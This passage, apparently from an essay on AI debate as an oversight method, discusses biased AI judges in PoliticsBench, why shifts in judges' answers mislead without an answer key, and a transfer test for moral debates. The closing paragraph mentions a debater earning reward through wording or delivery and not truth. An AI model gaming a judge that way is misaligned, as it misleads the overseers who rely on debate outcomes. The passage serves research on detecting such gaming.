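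A judge can also score a balanced response as leaning to one side. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), where positive scores mean left, three AI judges gave average scores of +50.1 to a deliberately left-leaning response, −62.3 to a right-leaning one and +15.5 to a balanced one. If the verdict depended on which side of zero the score fell, the left would win a balanced debate. Subtracting the judge's score from before the debate would remove this error if it were constant, so rewarding the shift has a practical advantage when developers can't find a neutral judge. The subtraction wouldn't help if the judge also responded more strongly to arguments from one side.

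### The same results without the answers

The factual experiments show how little we can learn from changes in judges' answers and confidence alone. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 25% of human judges changed their answer after a debate, with confidence rising by 10 points, and 42.5% changed it after a consultancy, with confidence rising by 16. Without an answer key, consultancy would have looked like the more effective way to help people think. Rahman and colleagues' judges also changed their answers more often after consultancies, in 35% to 38% of sessions compared with 24% to 28% for debates. Only the answer key shows that the changes after debates were mostly toward the correct answer, while those after consultancies were not.

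Studies of moral debates have no answer key, so Sachdeva and van Nuenen can report that Gemini gave way far more often than GPT-4.1, but not whether it was right to. Carro and colleagues excluded subjective questions from their 2026 experiments for this reason. They note that a debate might shift judges' beliefs on such questions without improving their judgement, and they plan a separate study using measures such as bias and fairness. None of the debate studies described here recorded a judge's confidence in a moral claim both before and after hearing two opposing debaters.

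One test from the 2026 experiments would work without an answer key. Some human judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the one they answered after it, though their final accuracy was not significantly better than chance. Developers could ask Mara about factory-farmed pigs before and after she hears a debate about factory-farmed chickens. If her credence about chickens jumps but her credence about pigs doesn't change, she should be able to name a difference between the animals that explains this. If she can't, the debater may have earned its reward through wording or delivery.
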